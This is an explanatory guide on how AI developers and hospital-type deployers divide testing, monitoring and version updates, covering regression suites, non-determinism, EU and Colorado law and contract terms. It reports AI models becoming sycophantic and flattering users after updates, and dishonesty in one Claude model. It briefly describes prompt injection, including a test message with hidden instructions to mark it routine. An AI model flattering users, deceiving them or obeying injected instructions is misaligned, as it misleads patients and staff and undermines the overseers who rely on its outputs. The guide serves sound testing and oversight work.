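# How AI developers and deployers test, monitor and update a system's learned behaviour together

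## Why neither the developer nor the deployer can test the system alone

Many organisations now run services on artificial intelligence (AI) models that another company trained. A bank or hospital, for example, pays for access to a model, connects it to its own records and offers the result to staff or customers, while the company that trained the model keeps changing it. Both organisations therefore have to test, monitor and update the system, and each has information that the other lacks. They share this information using methods that come mostly from software engineering, with some from medical regulation and military procurement.

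### Models, systems and versions

A model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. In training, a computer gradually adjusts the weights to bring the model's outputs on many examples closer to a target. A system's learned behaviour is what it does because of this training, rather than because of rules a programmer wrote. The most relevant kind of model here is the large language model, which takes in text and produces text.

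People use a model as part of a larger system, which includes written instructions sent with every request, a search through local documents, filters, and ordinary software that files or displays the answer. Drawing on their experience at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warned in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* that such systems are expensive to maintain.

Suppose a hospital builds an assistant for the messages patients send through its website. The assistant sorts each message by urgency and drafts a reply, which a nurse checks, corrects and sends. The hospital writes the assistant's instructions, supplies its own prescribing guidelines and clinic hours, and requires every answer in a fixed format so that its records software can file it. A technology company trains the model and hosts it on its own computers, and the hospital sends it requests over the internet.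 The company is the developer because it can change the learned behaviour, and the hospital is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. The company has just announced that a new version, friendlier in tone and better at reasoning, will replace the current one in three months.

A model version is a fixed set of trained weights that the developer offers under one name or date. A deployer can keep the weights the same by staying on one version, which is called pinning, but the developer can still change the software that serves the model. A silent update is a change to the weights or the serving software that the developer makes without telling the deployer. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, contrast this with ordinary software libraries, which arrive as numbered versions that the buyer can test before adopting. They cite three faults in the service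 behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, including routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests, all while the interface customers used stayed the same.

### Why nobody can correct learned behaviour line by line

If the assistant sorted messages by hand-written rules and missed a case of chest pain, a programmer could find the faulty rule and rewrite it without changing the others. A trained model has no such rule to rewrite. Sculley and colleagues observed that engineers turn to machine learning in exactly those cases where they cannot express the behaviour they want as program logic without relying on data. To change what the model does, the developer trains it further on new examples or rewards, which shifts weights that many other behaviours also depend on. Sculley and colleagues called this problem "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They were writing before large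 language models existed, but later work on language models supports their point.

One such experiment resembles the hospital's announced update. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real conversations, rewrote the model's side in a warmer style that aimed to keep the content, and trained five language models on the result. They then asked the original and warm models questions with checkable answers. The warm models were wrong more often, by 7.43 percentage points on average and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The average gap grew to 11.9 points when the question came with an expression of sadness. Yet the warm models scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which did worse on general knowledge. The researchers also trained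 three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, terse style and saw no comparable loss of accuracy, so further training alone probably did not cause the errors. A developer that relied on the standard tests would have passed most of the warm models, and the errors would first have appeared at the hospital, where patients often write when they are worried.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that staff test many small adjustments separately, combine them, and evaluate the whole before launch. Each adjustment in this update had looked beneficial on its own, but in the company's early assessment, the combination weakened the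 reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. One adjustment added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in the prepared tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests before launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

Fixing one problem can also make another worse. Anthropic found that training material on business skills and on resisting hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7, and left that material out when it trained Opus 4.8, according to *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*. Honesty improved, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the test results in *Claude Opus 4.8*, noticed that the model had become somewhat worse at resisting prompt injection, an attack in which an outsider hides instructions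 in the text that a model reads. He thought the missing training was the likely cause.

It is less clear whether a developer could foresee such effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated search to build 6,575 small training sets that read like ordinary material but shift some unrelated behaviour. Machine-learning researchers who were shown a sample of 64 predicted the effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model predicted it in 86%. These figures measure how poorly experts spot such effects by reading the data, not how often everyday training causes them, since the search was for surprising data.

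Looking inside the model may work better. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) studied steering, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining by adding a learned direction to its internal activity as it runs. Across 67 behaviours in three models, steering one behaviour often changed others, but the researchers could largely predict the direction of these changes beforehand from the model's internal state. The side effects of further training may be harder to forecast. A deployer of a hosted model could not use this method for either steering or training, because it has no access to the model's internals.

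### The same input, different outputs

Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, so one successful test run is good evidence that it will pass again. Language models are non-deterministic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs. Some of this variation is deliberate. A language model generates text piece by piece, computing a probability for each possible next piece, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable piece, so in principle the output should never vary.

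A model's answers can vary between runs even at temperature zero. *GYROval* (2026) recounts a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran a large model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. The company, as quoted by Willison (2025), attributes this mainly to the load on the server. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how many other customers are sending requests at that moment. A different batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. A tiny rounding difference is sometimes enough to change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then differs too. Engineers can remove the effect by making the arithmetic independent of batch size, but LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this causes an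 average slowdown of about 34%, which gives a commercial host some reason to leave the variation in.

How much variation between runs matters depends on the use. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that one small commercial model gave distinct outputs in roughly 24% of exact repeats at temperature zero, though the wording overlapped heavily. Slight changes to the input raised the figure to 57%. A nurse loses nothing by reading the same advice in different words, but an urgency label that changes between runs does matter. If the assistant mislabels a certain kind of message one time in twenty, a single test run will miss the fault 95% of the time, and ten independent runs will all miss it about 60% of the time.

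Random variation in a model's outputs also makes unannounced updates hard to detect. When Chishti and colleagues tested several Claude models on programming tasks, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspected a change on Anthropic's side. But they had run each prompt only three to five times, and some prompts produced code that passed in one run and failed in another, so the failure could also have been chance, and they had no way to tell which from outside.

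### What each party can see

In the hospital's case the knowledge divides roughly as follows.

| | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, rewards and internal test results | Has them | Sees what the developer publishes |
| Weights and internal activity | Full access | No access |
| Coming changes | Plans them | Depends on notices, or notices a difference in the output |
| Patients' messages | Pass through its computers, though contract or privacy law may bar staff from reading them | Reads them every day |
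| Local guidelines, formats and clinic hours | Sees only fragments, inside requests | Writes and maintains them |
| What happens after a wrong answer | Learns of it if somebody reports it | Deals with it |

People have used each half of this table to argue that one party should carry the responsibility, including in a public consultation by the US telecommunications agency NTIA. Some respondents said that developers make the critical early decisions and have privileged knowledge of the model. Others answered that a system's effects depend on where and how it is used, so one think tank wanted regulators to concentrate on deployers. In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), NTIA favoured shared responsibility. It said developers should tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers should report refinements and actual effects back so that developers can adjust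 the system. It also noted that the roles can overlap. A deployer that fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data) becomes a developer of the result.

A developer has the staff and computing power to test more, and one good test can protect thousands of customers, but without local knowledge it would have to guess what each of them needs. In the trial by Chishti and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped some outputs in extra descriptive data. A person reading the answer might not care, but the hospital's records software could reject the whole draft, and only the hospital knows that. Chishti and colleagues add that release notes describe general improvements and leave out formatting, error handling and the rules of a particular trade. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) write in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a survey for the US standards institute NIST, that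 tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings and cannot account for how people behave in real use.

The hospital can write excellent tests for its own messages, but it cannot run them on a version that the developer has not yet let it try. When a test fails, the hospital sees the wrong answer but not the cause, and it can only reword its instructions or add a check of its own.

### Where the practice comes from

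For a long time, the people who wrote a program and the people who ran it worked in separate departments. *Agile Infrastructure & Operations* (Debois, 2008) described the two in large companies as separated "by design". Debois and Buytaert recall in *From Dev/Ops to DevOps* that, as a result, developers finished against a deadline and threw the code "over the wall", and operations staff had to find out for themselves what it needed to run.

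DevOps, the movement to join the two sides, started slowly. At a conference in Toronto in 2008, someone proposed an open session on the subject to Patrick Debois, a Belgian consultant, but nobody else was interested, as Debois recorded in *Agile 2008 Toronto* (2008). The following year, a talk by John Allspaw on making more than ten releases a day attracted attention, and Debois called a two-day meeting in Ghent. Fewer than 50 people came, according to John Willis, who attended and wrote an account for IT Revolution (2012). Debois chose the name "DevOps" because the one he had wanted, "Agile System Administration Days", was too long for a Twitter hashtag, as he explained in *InfoQ Interview 2012*. Rao and colleagues write that the field was coalescing around DevOps by 2008, which seems slightly early given these recollections. The working habits of DevOps became standard: small changes, automatic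 tests before each one, and shared responsibility for what happens afterwards.

MLOps applied those habits to machine learning, where data and trained models need the same care as code. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) found several competing definitions. In one, MLOps is simply an extension of DevOps; another emphasizes collaboration between data scientists and IT staff. Both depend on people being able to work together closely, and Sculley and colleagues had recommended putting researchers and engineers on the same team. A hosted model separates these groups again, this time into two companies, with the developer protecting its trade secrets and the deployer protecting its patients' confidential information.

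Armed forces adopted planned revision for different reasons. Their equipment stays in service for decades, and ships are only occasionally available for refitting. Some programmes therefore use block upgrades, which are bundles of changes that they test and field together at planned intervals. The US Navy has done this with its submarine sonar.

### The cycle of shared work

The work that the hospital and the developer have to share forms a loop:

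agree → test → release → watch → revise → agree

The developer and the hospital first agree on who tests what, and turn the hospital's needs into behavioural requirements, which are written, measurable conditions such as a minimum share of urgent messages that the assistant must label as urgent. Then they test the candidate version. They look mainly for regressions, cases that the old version handled well and the new one handles worse. To find them, the hospital keeps a regression suite, a set of test cases that it reruns whenever the system changes. It can also run a replay test, which feeds the candidate recorded messages to see what it would have done. Checks that engineers run are called developmental tests. In an operational test, nurses use the assistant under realistic conditions. An update that does not meet the behavioural requirements does not pass the release gate.

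In a staged release, an update that passes the tests starts in a single clinic and spreads to others if the measurements remain satisfactory. If they do not, the clinic can return to the previous version, which is called a rollback. The developer and the hospital both then watch for drift, a change over time in the inputs, the system's behaviour or its results. Drift can begin outside the model, as when a flu season changes what patients write about. Nurses' corrections and error reports go to the developer, which may retrain the model, and to the hospital's staff, who may rewrite the instructions. Either change can disrupt behaviour that was satisfactory before, so the revised system has to go through the tests again.

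## Dividing the testing and writing it into the agreement

The developer and the hospital have to agree on who does what, because a test that each expects the other to run may never happen. They can divide most tasks by asking who has the necessary information and who can act on the result. By that rule, the developer tests the model's general abilities and safety, and the hospital uses its own messages, guidelines and formats to test the assistant. The hospital also trains the nurses, since it employs them and sets their procedures.

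Monitoring and incident handling need both parties. A nurse may notice that an urgency label was wrong, but only the developer can find out whether other customers had the same problem. Their interests differ most over when to change versions, because the developer needs computers and staff for every old version it keeps running, and the hospital has to run another round of tests for every change.

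### Two published proposals

In May 2026, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group under the standards body OASIS, published a detailed allocation of responsibilities, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0*. The framework divides an AI system into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform and model) and describes eight roles that organisations can have in them. Its basic rule is that each component has exactly one accountable party, which answers for the result even if others do some of the work.

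In CoSAI's terms, the technology company is the model provider and also runs the platform. The hospital is both the application developer, because it wrote the instructions and connected the model to its records, and the organisation using the system. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for the model's safety and security, and expects it to test the model against attacks, document its limits and publish information about versions and vulnerabilities. The application developer checks inputs, filters outputs and is responsible for the application's own safety systems. The organisation using the system is responsible for user training, usage policies and rules on when staff may override the system. It must also evaluate the model before choosing it, so CoSAI does not treat the model provider's tests as sufficient. If the hospital had bought a finished assistant instead, the vendor would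 be responsible for the instructions and the retrieved documents, and the hospital mainly for governance, data policy and training.

CoSAI uses the example of a prompt injection attack that makes a chatbot reveal personal data to show how responsibility is divided. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses, and the platform provider for keeping customers' systems isolated from one another. The application developer should have limited what the chatbot could reach, and the deploying organisation should have classified the data and prepared a response. Each party therefore has something to fix, and CoSAI hopes this will replace the usual exchange of blame.

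CoSAI's framework does not always follow its own rule of one accountable party. Its summary of the evidence to collect names two accountable parties for three of the five layers, and its guidance on highly autonomous agents has two companies share accountability. None of its responsibility tables has a row for deciding whether to adopt a new model version. CoSAI expects the framework to speed up responses to incidents but gives no data from organisations that have tried it.

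In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (November 2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues propose dividing the work by stage: development of the base model, development of a product that uses it, and monitoring after release. Most of them work for Google, which sells such models. After release, they want the product's developer to track drift and the system's stability, and the organisation that adopts the product to check whether clinical work remains safe. For consumer products, the adopting organisation would check users' safety and how they use the product.

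They also want clinical and development teams to set the pass thresholds together, based on the clinical risk, instead of using one standard figure. This makes sense for the hospital's assistant because nurses and doctors know the harm a missed emergency can cause, and the developer knows roughly what a model can achieve and how much its scores vary between runs.

The division of work after release fits the example less well. Because the hospital built the product, it would have to track drift as well as clinical safety, but the company that hosts the model knows first when the weights or the serving software change. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues report no trial of their division of labour. They acknowledge that data held in separate organisations may limit monitoring, and that the health sector still has to define the shared responsibilities and work out the costs.

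### What European law requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between a provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and a deployer, which uses it. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include recruitment tools and some systems in health care. The provider of a high-risk system must document it, put it through a conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements), plan how to monitor it after release and maintain a quality management system.

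The deployer has less to do. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, it must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and make sure any input data it controls suits the system's purpose. It must also inform the provider of risks, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions. INNOQ's *Article 26*, a plain-language summary, also lists human oversight, staff training and keeping logs for at least six months.

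A hospital that builds its own assistant may have the provider's duties as well. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even free of charge. The hospital in the example probably fits that definition, although it rents the underlying model.

The law firm Taylor Wessing points out that the deployer of someone else's finished system can also become a provider. Under Article 25 of the Act, this happens if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies such a system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a clinic would be changing the purpose if it bought a general writing assistant and began using it to rank emergency patients.

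The original provider is then no longer the provider of the changed system, but it still has to help. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires it to give the new provider, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing and validation. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one, so one sentence in a developer's terms could leave the clinic without help.

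A separate rule fits the hospital's situation better. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the company that supplies its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amendment also made breaches of both rules punishable by fines.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III), and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered through the existing product-safety laws listed in Annex I. Lawmakers delayed them because technical standards and national arrangements for assessment were late. Either date could apply to the assistant, since Annex III includes emergency patient triage and Annex I includes medical devices.

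Systems already on the market or in service by those dates are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Replacing the model might count as a significant change, in which case a routine update could bring an older assistant under the Act.

Some other duties do apply in December 2026. The hospital must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, a weaker duty than the original one to ensure it. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to those who build systems on them. When the delay received final approval, ComplexDiscovery reported that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 and the enforcement role of the EU's AI Office had not changed.

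### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado has written a similar division into state law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters, and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the older law in April 2026. The new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could still delay the start.

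Under the new law, the developer must give each deployer a description of intended uses, known limitations and the kinds of training data, along with instructions for monitoring and human review. It must also give notice of material updates within a reasonable time. An update is material if the developer knows, or should know, that it is likely to affect the system's outputs or performance in a way that matters for the intended use. The definition covers changes to model parameters, associated software and default settings. Public release notes count as notice only if the developer also tells each deployer directly that they have been published.

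The deployer must tell people that it uses such a system, explain adverse decisions within 30 days and offer human review where commercially reasonable. Both parties must keep records for at least three years, and the developer's must include version identifiers and logs of changes. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and ArentFox Schiff puts the penalties at up to $20,000 per violation.

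A hospital in Colorado would gain little from the rule on updates. The Colorado General Assembly exempted health-care organisations subject to the federal privacy law HIPAA from most of the statute, except in employment matters, and extended the exemption to companies that handle data for them. Such a hospital must still give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, but it would need a contract term to get the notice of updates that a lender or an employer receives by law.

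### The terms an agreement needs

Colorado's definition of a material update is a reasonable model for a contract clause, but it leaves the developer to judge which changes matter. A developer that trains a model to be warmer might sincerely regard the change as cosmetic, even though Ibrahim and colleagues found that such training can increase medical errors. The hospital should therefore ask for notice of every change to the weights, and of any change to the serving software that could alter outputs. It also needs prompt notice of faults, because a clause about planned updates might not cover accidents such as Anthropic's routing errors in August 2025. The parties can still agree in advance on kinds of change that need no new approval.

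Notice helps only if the hospital can test the new version while the old one is still running. If testing takes six weeks and introducing the update clinic by clinic takes four, the developer's three months' notice leaves about three weeks to repair a regression and test again. Published terms may allow less time. In its 2025 documentation, Anthropic promised customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, which is shorter than the ten weeks the hospital needs even if everything goes well. The agreement should give the hospital access to the new version from the day of the notice and keep the old version available for a fixed period after the switch, in case the hospital needs to roll back.

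The hospital also needs records. At a minimum, CoSAI expects a model provider to supply a description of the model, documentation of its training data, bias evaluations, the results of simulated attacks and an inventory of software components. These describe the model in general, but to investigate a particular wrong answer, the hospital needs to know which version produced it and when. The agreement should therefore require a version identifier with every response and access to any logs the developer keeps.

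Rights to data need more care. Patients' messages make realistic tests and useful training examples, but a right to process them for the service need not include a right to train on them. In 2025, OpenAI's terms for business customers ruled out training on their data unless they agreed. This default protects patients, but the developer learns little from failures at the hospital unless the hospital shares some. The agreement should therefore set separate terms for using data to run the service, to test candidates and to retrain the model. It should also bar the developer from training on the hospital's test cases because, as Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn, a model may do well on questions that were in its training data without reasoning well about new ones.

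Finally, the hospital has to be able to stop using the assistant at once, without the developer's consent. The developer may need to cut off the service during a security emergency, so the agreement should require it to notify the hospital immediately, and the hospital should have staff ready to sort messages by hand. CoSAI leaves penalties and compensation to laws and contracts, so the parties also have to write down what happens if one of them fails to do its part.

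With these terms, the hospital and the developer could divide the work as follows.

| Task | Accountable party | What the other party contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model's general capabilities and safety | Developer | Hospital reads the results and names risks they leave out |
| Test the assistant on local messages, guidelines and formats | Hospital | Developer gives early access and helps to explain failures |
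| Set pass thresholds | Hospital, after working them out with the developer | Developer advises on what a test can measure and a model can achieve |
| Maintain instructions, guidelines and connections to records | Hospital | Developer documents how the model handles them |
| Train the nurses | Hospital | Developer supplies instructions for use and known limitations |
| Monitor the model and its servers | Developer | Hospital reports unexplained changes |
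| Monitor urgency labels, corrections and harm to patients | Hospital | Developer supplies version identifiers and logs |
| Protect patients during an incident | Hospital | Developer answers urgent questions and restores the old version if asked |
| Find and repair a fault in the model | Developer | Hospital supplies examples that it may lawfully share |
| Decide when to move to a new version | Hospital, up to the agreed retirement date | Developer keeps the old version running until then |
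| Stop the assistant | Hospital, at any time | Developer may suspend the service in a security emergency, with immediate notice |

### Should each party be liable for what it controls?

CoSAI's rule of one accountable party suggests that each party should be liable for what it controls. The main argument for this is that a developer that pays for faults in its model has a reason to find them, while one that also had to pay for every customer's careless use might refuse to serve hospitals. Colorado's law takes this approach in discrimination cases. Courts must divide fault between developer and deployer according to the part each played, and a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The law also voids most contract terms that would make one party cover liability for the other's discriminatory acts, so a large developer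 cannot simply pass that risk on to a small customer.

Critics answer that real systems do not divide so neatly. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment*, describe an assessment for a municipality considering a recruitment tool. The tool interviews applicants by chat, scores their answers and gives recruiters a ranked list. The vendor described it as support for recruiters, who would make the decisions. But recruiters could not change the scores, and with hundreds of applicants, accepting the ranking would be far easier than departing from it. Outsourced human assessors produced some of the scores after reading whole interviews, and the recruiters' screen did not show which scores came from them.

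The vendor's own tests had found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity in its most-used scoring models. But its risk work focused on the models and did not fully address the human scoring or the pressure to accept the ranking. Brännström and colleagues concluded that responsibility for these remaining risks might in practice shift to the municipality. The vendor controlled the screen and the municipality controlled the recruiters' workload, so neither controlled the whole problem. The researchers published the assessment mainly to demonstrate their method. It was a single assessment made before the tool went into use, so it shows how such a gap can arise but not how often one leads to harm.

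Small deployers also lack the staff to use the control that an agreement gives them. CoSAI's plan for adopting its framework calls for a committee with an executive sponsor and a lead for each of the five layers, and for revised vendor contracts in the first month of a 90-day implementation phase. A large hospital could do this, but a two-doctor practice that signs up on a website has nobody to fill those posts and little chance of changing the terms. The European Union weakened its staff-training duty partly because of the burden on smaller companies, which saves them work but does not provide the missing tests. A developer could help more by running small customers' test cases for them, or by offering a standard contract with the terms a large hospital would negotiate.

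The public is likely to blame the deployer first. CoSAI cites the case of Air Canada, which had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misdescribed the airline's bereavement policy. To recover such a loss from the developer, a deployer has to show that the model was at fault, which Chishti and colleagues found is difficult from outside. Dividing liability by fault therefore favours whichever party has the records, and a small deployer without version identifiers, logs or repeated test results may have a good claim that it cannot prove.

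## Writing the shared tests and judging whether an update passes

The hospital has three months to decide whether to accept the friendlier model. It needs its own tests because the developer's benchmark scores are not enough to base the decision on. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, point out that a model at the top of a public coding ranking may still break a bank's formatting rules. The hospital also needs to fix the rule for passing its tests before it sees any results.

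Chishti and colleagues propose a procedure for deployers in this position:

1. Write down the behavioural requirements, each with a measurable threshold.
2. Group the test cases by the kind of risk they represent.
3. Run each case several times on the candidate version, and record the model's name, the date and the version of the instructions.
4. Compare each group's result with that group's own threshold.
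5. If any group falls short, block the update and review it. Staff may then reword the instructions, change the workflow or switch to a fallback, and test again.

### Requirements that a test can check

A hospital's first requirement will probably be something like "replies should be accurate", which is too vague to test. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, recommends breaking words like "accurate" into properties that a program or reviewer can check. For a chatbot that answers from a set of documents, "accurate" could mean that the documents support every factual claim, that dates and numbers match the source, and that the chatbot declines to answer when the documents do not cover the question.

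A usable requirement should also specify the messages it applies to and the required pass rate. With a requirement such as "Of the messages that two nurses have independently judged urgent, the assistant labels at least 99% as urgent", the hospital and the developer would reach the same verdict from the same results. "The assistant handles emergencies well" leaves out both the messages and the pass rate.

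To group its test cases, the hospital could start with the six kinds of risk listed in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026): factual errors and omissions, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability under change, and deliberate misuse. Instability needs no test cases of its own, because the hospital checks for it by rerunning the whole suite after every change. Two groups specific to the assistant, missed emergencies and format, complete the suite. The thresholds below are only illustrations.

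| Kind of risk | Example of a test case | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | A question about a bill that mentions chest pain in the last line | Urgent label in at least 99% of cases |
| Factual error or omission | A question about a dose that the hospital's guideline changed last year | Nurses accept at least 95% of drafts |
| Out-of-scope advice | A request for a diagnosis | Assistant refers the patient to a nurse every time |
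| Privacy | A relative asks for a patient's test results | No disclosure in any run |
| Bias | The same symptoms in fluent and in halting English | Rates of urgent labels differ by no more than 2 points |
| Deliberate misuse | A message with hidden instructions to mark it as routine | No run follows the instructions |
| Format | A message full of quotation marks and line breaks | Records software accepts every draft |

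Separate thresholds prevent a gain in one group of tests from offsetting a loss in another. In Chishti and colleagues' example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, along with some mandatory ones. It must also follow the required format every time and commit no security violations, so an update that leaked one password would fail even if it wrote better database code.

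The hospital should run the same suite when it changes its own instructions. Commey added a few generic rules to the prompts for Qwen 2.5, a small open model, and tested it on two sets of 30 cases. The number of cases that passed every check rose from 4 to 22 for extracting data from text, but fell from 26 to 9 for answering from sources with citations. Commey generated a third of the extraction cases and half of the citation cases from templates, and ran each case only once, so the exact figures mean little, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance.

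### A small trial of the procedure

Chishti and colleagues tried their method on 25 prompts asking for code in authentication, data validation, and structured output such as JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. They ran each prompt three to five times on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. Authentication and database code stayed stable from model to model, but structured output varied. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the prompt called for Python, and two other models changed the type of error the code reports. A single pass rate for all 25 prompts would have obscured this difference.

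The trial shows little more than that a small team can carry out the procedure. Chishti and colleagues wrote the prompts around failures they expected and chose the thresholds by intuition. They used Claude's public website, which does not display exact version identifiers. Some of their comparisons, such as Haiku with Opus, were between a small product and a large one, so the differences may not resemble those between successive versions of one model. They did not compare their gates with a simpler method, so we don't know how many harmful updates the gates would stop that an ordinary average would let through. They call the work exploratory and list how to design suites, choose thresholds and set the number of runs as open problems.

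### Who supplies the cases, and who may see them

Most of the test cases should come from the hospital, which has the real messages and the nurses who know the right answers. If one message in 200 is an emergency, a random sample of 1,000 contains about five, far too few to test the most important requirement, so the hospital has to collect extra emergencies and report them as a separate group. Commey also recommends including near misses, which are cases that look alike but need different handling. For example, a left arm that has felt heavy since this morning is urgent, but an arm that is sore after yesterday's vaccination usually is not.

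The developer can tell the hospital what it changed in training and what other customers have reported, which the hospital has no other way of knowing. If the developer says it trained the new version to be warmer, the hospital can add messages from frightened and grieving patients to the tests, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when users expressed sadness.

Some cases should stay hidden from the developer, so that they do not end up in its training data and inflate the score. Commey suggests building private test sets from internal data, using material written after the model's training ended, and paraphrasing old cases and checking whether the score drops. The agreement can forbid training on the hospital's cases, but the hospital would struggle to detect a breach. It is safer to keep an open set that the developer can use to reproduce and repair failures, and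 a private set that the hospital uses only at the release gate.

With a hosted model, the second set is not fully private, because every test message passes through the developer's computers. The hospital can still keep the correct answers to itself and replace some of the cases after each update. Its staff should also not keep rewording the instructions until the private cases pass, because that fits the instructions to those cases, and the score no longer predicts how the assistant will handle other messages.

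Past failures are a particularly good source of tests. Suppose a patient asks to renew a prescription and adds that one arm has felt heavy since the morning. The assistant labels the message routine, and a nurse catches the mistake. Staff remove the patient's details, and two clinicians agree on the right label. Staff then run the message about 20 times on the current version to see whether the assistant always mislabels it or only occasionally does. They also write several variants, with another symptom or worse spelling, so that a fix has to work for more than the original message. They add the case to the suite permanently, with a note of its origin. Commey advises recording whether each case is invented, sampled from real use or derived from a failure.

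Test cases derived from failures are harder than ordinary messages, so a 90% pass rate on them may be excellent and does not predict the pass rate on a normal day. Someone also has to keep the expected answers up to date, or the assistant will fail tests for correctly giving the clinic's new opening hours.

### Why a better average can hide worse behaviour

Suppose the old version handles 900 of 1,000 test messages correctly and the new one handles 920. The new version may have corrected 20 errors and introduced none, or corrected 80 and introduced 60. The average is the same either way, but in the second case the system now mishandles 60 messages of the kind nurses had learned to trust it with.

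In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) call a change from a right answer to a wrong one a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that change this way, which is 6% in the second example. They found negative flips in updates of several open models, across a range of tasks. They also trained a small add-on that steers the new model towards the old one's answers where the new model would otherwise go wrong, which cut the negative flip rate by up to 40%. With a hosted model, only the developer could do this. Echterhoff and colleagues also treat a change from one wrong answer to another as a problem, since users who had learned to work around the old mistake must relearn the system.

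In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) made an early case for regression suites for hosted models. They had five GPT-3.5 models classify online comments as toxic or harmless, using four prompts, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update. About 11% of answers went from right to wrong. Even when overall accuracy rose, the updated model nearly always misclassified at least one comment that the old one had got right.

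The losses were also uneven. In a set of discussions from the programming site GitHub, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of cases but 90% of the regressions. Ma and colleagues concluded that a deployer should set its thresholds for groups of similar cases. Individual answers change too often for each one to block an update, and an overall average would not reveal a loss concentrated among toxic comments. Chishti and colleagues' risk groups build on this idea.

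Ma and colleagues scored a single answer per case, so some of their flips may have been random variation. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, checked how much this matters by asking small open models 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Performance changed reliably on 21% of the questions between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and on 28% between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. For the Llama pair, comparing single answers missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the flips it found were noise. Both updates raised the average score, yet Llama became worse at physics and Qwen worse at law. The evidence on Qwen's losses is weaker, because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many losses.

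### Fifty runs of every item

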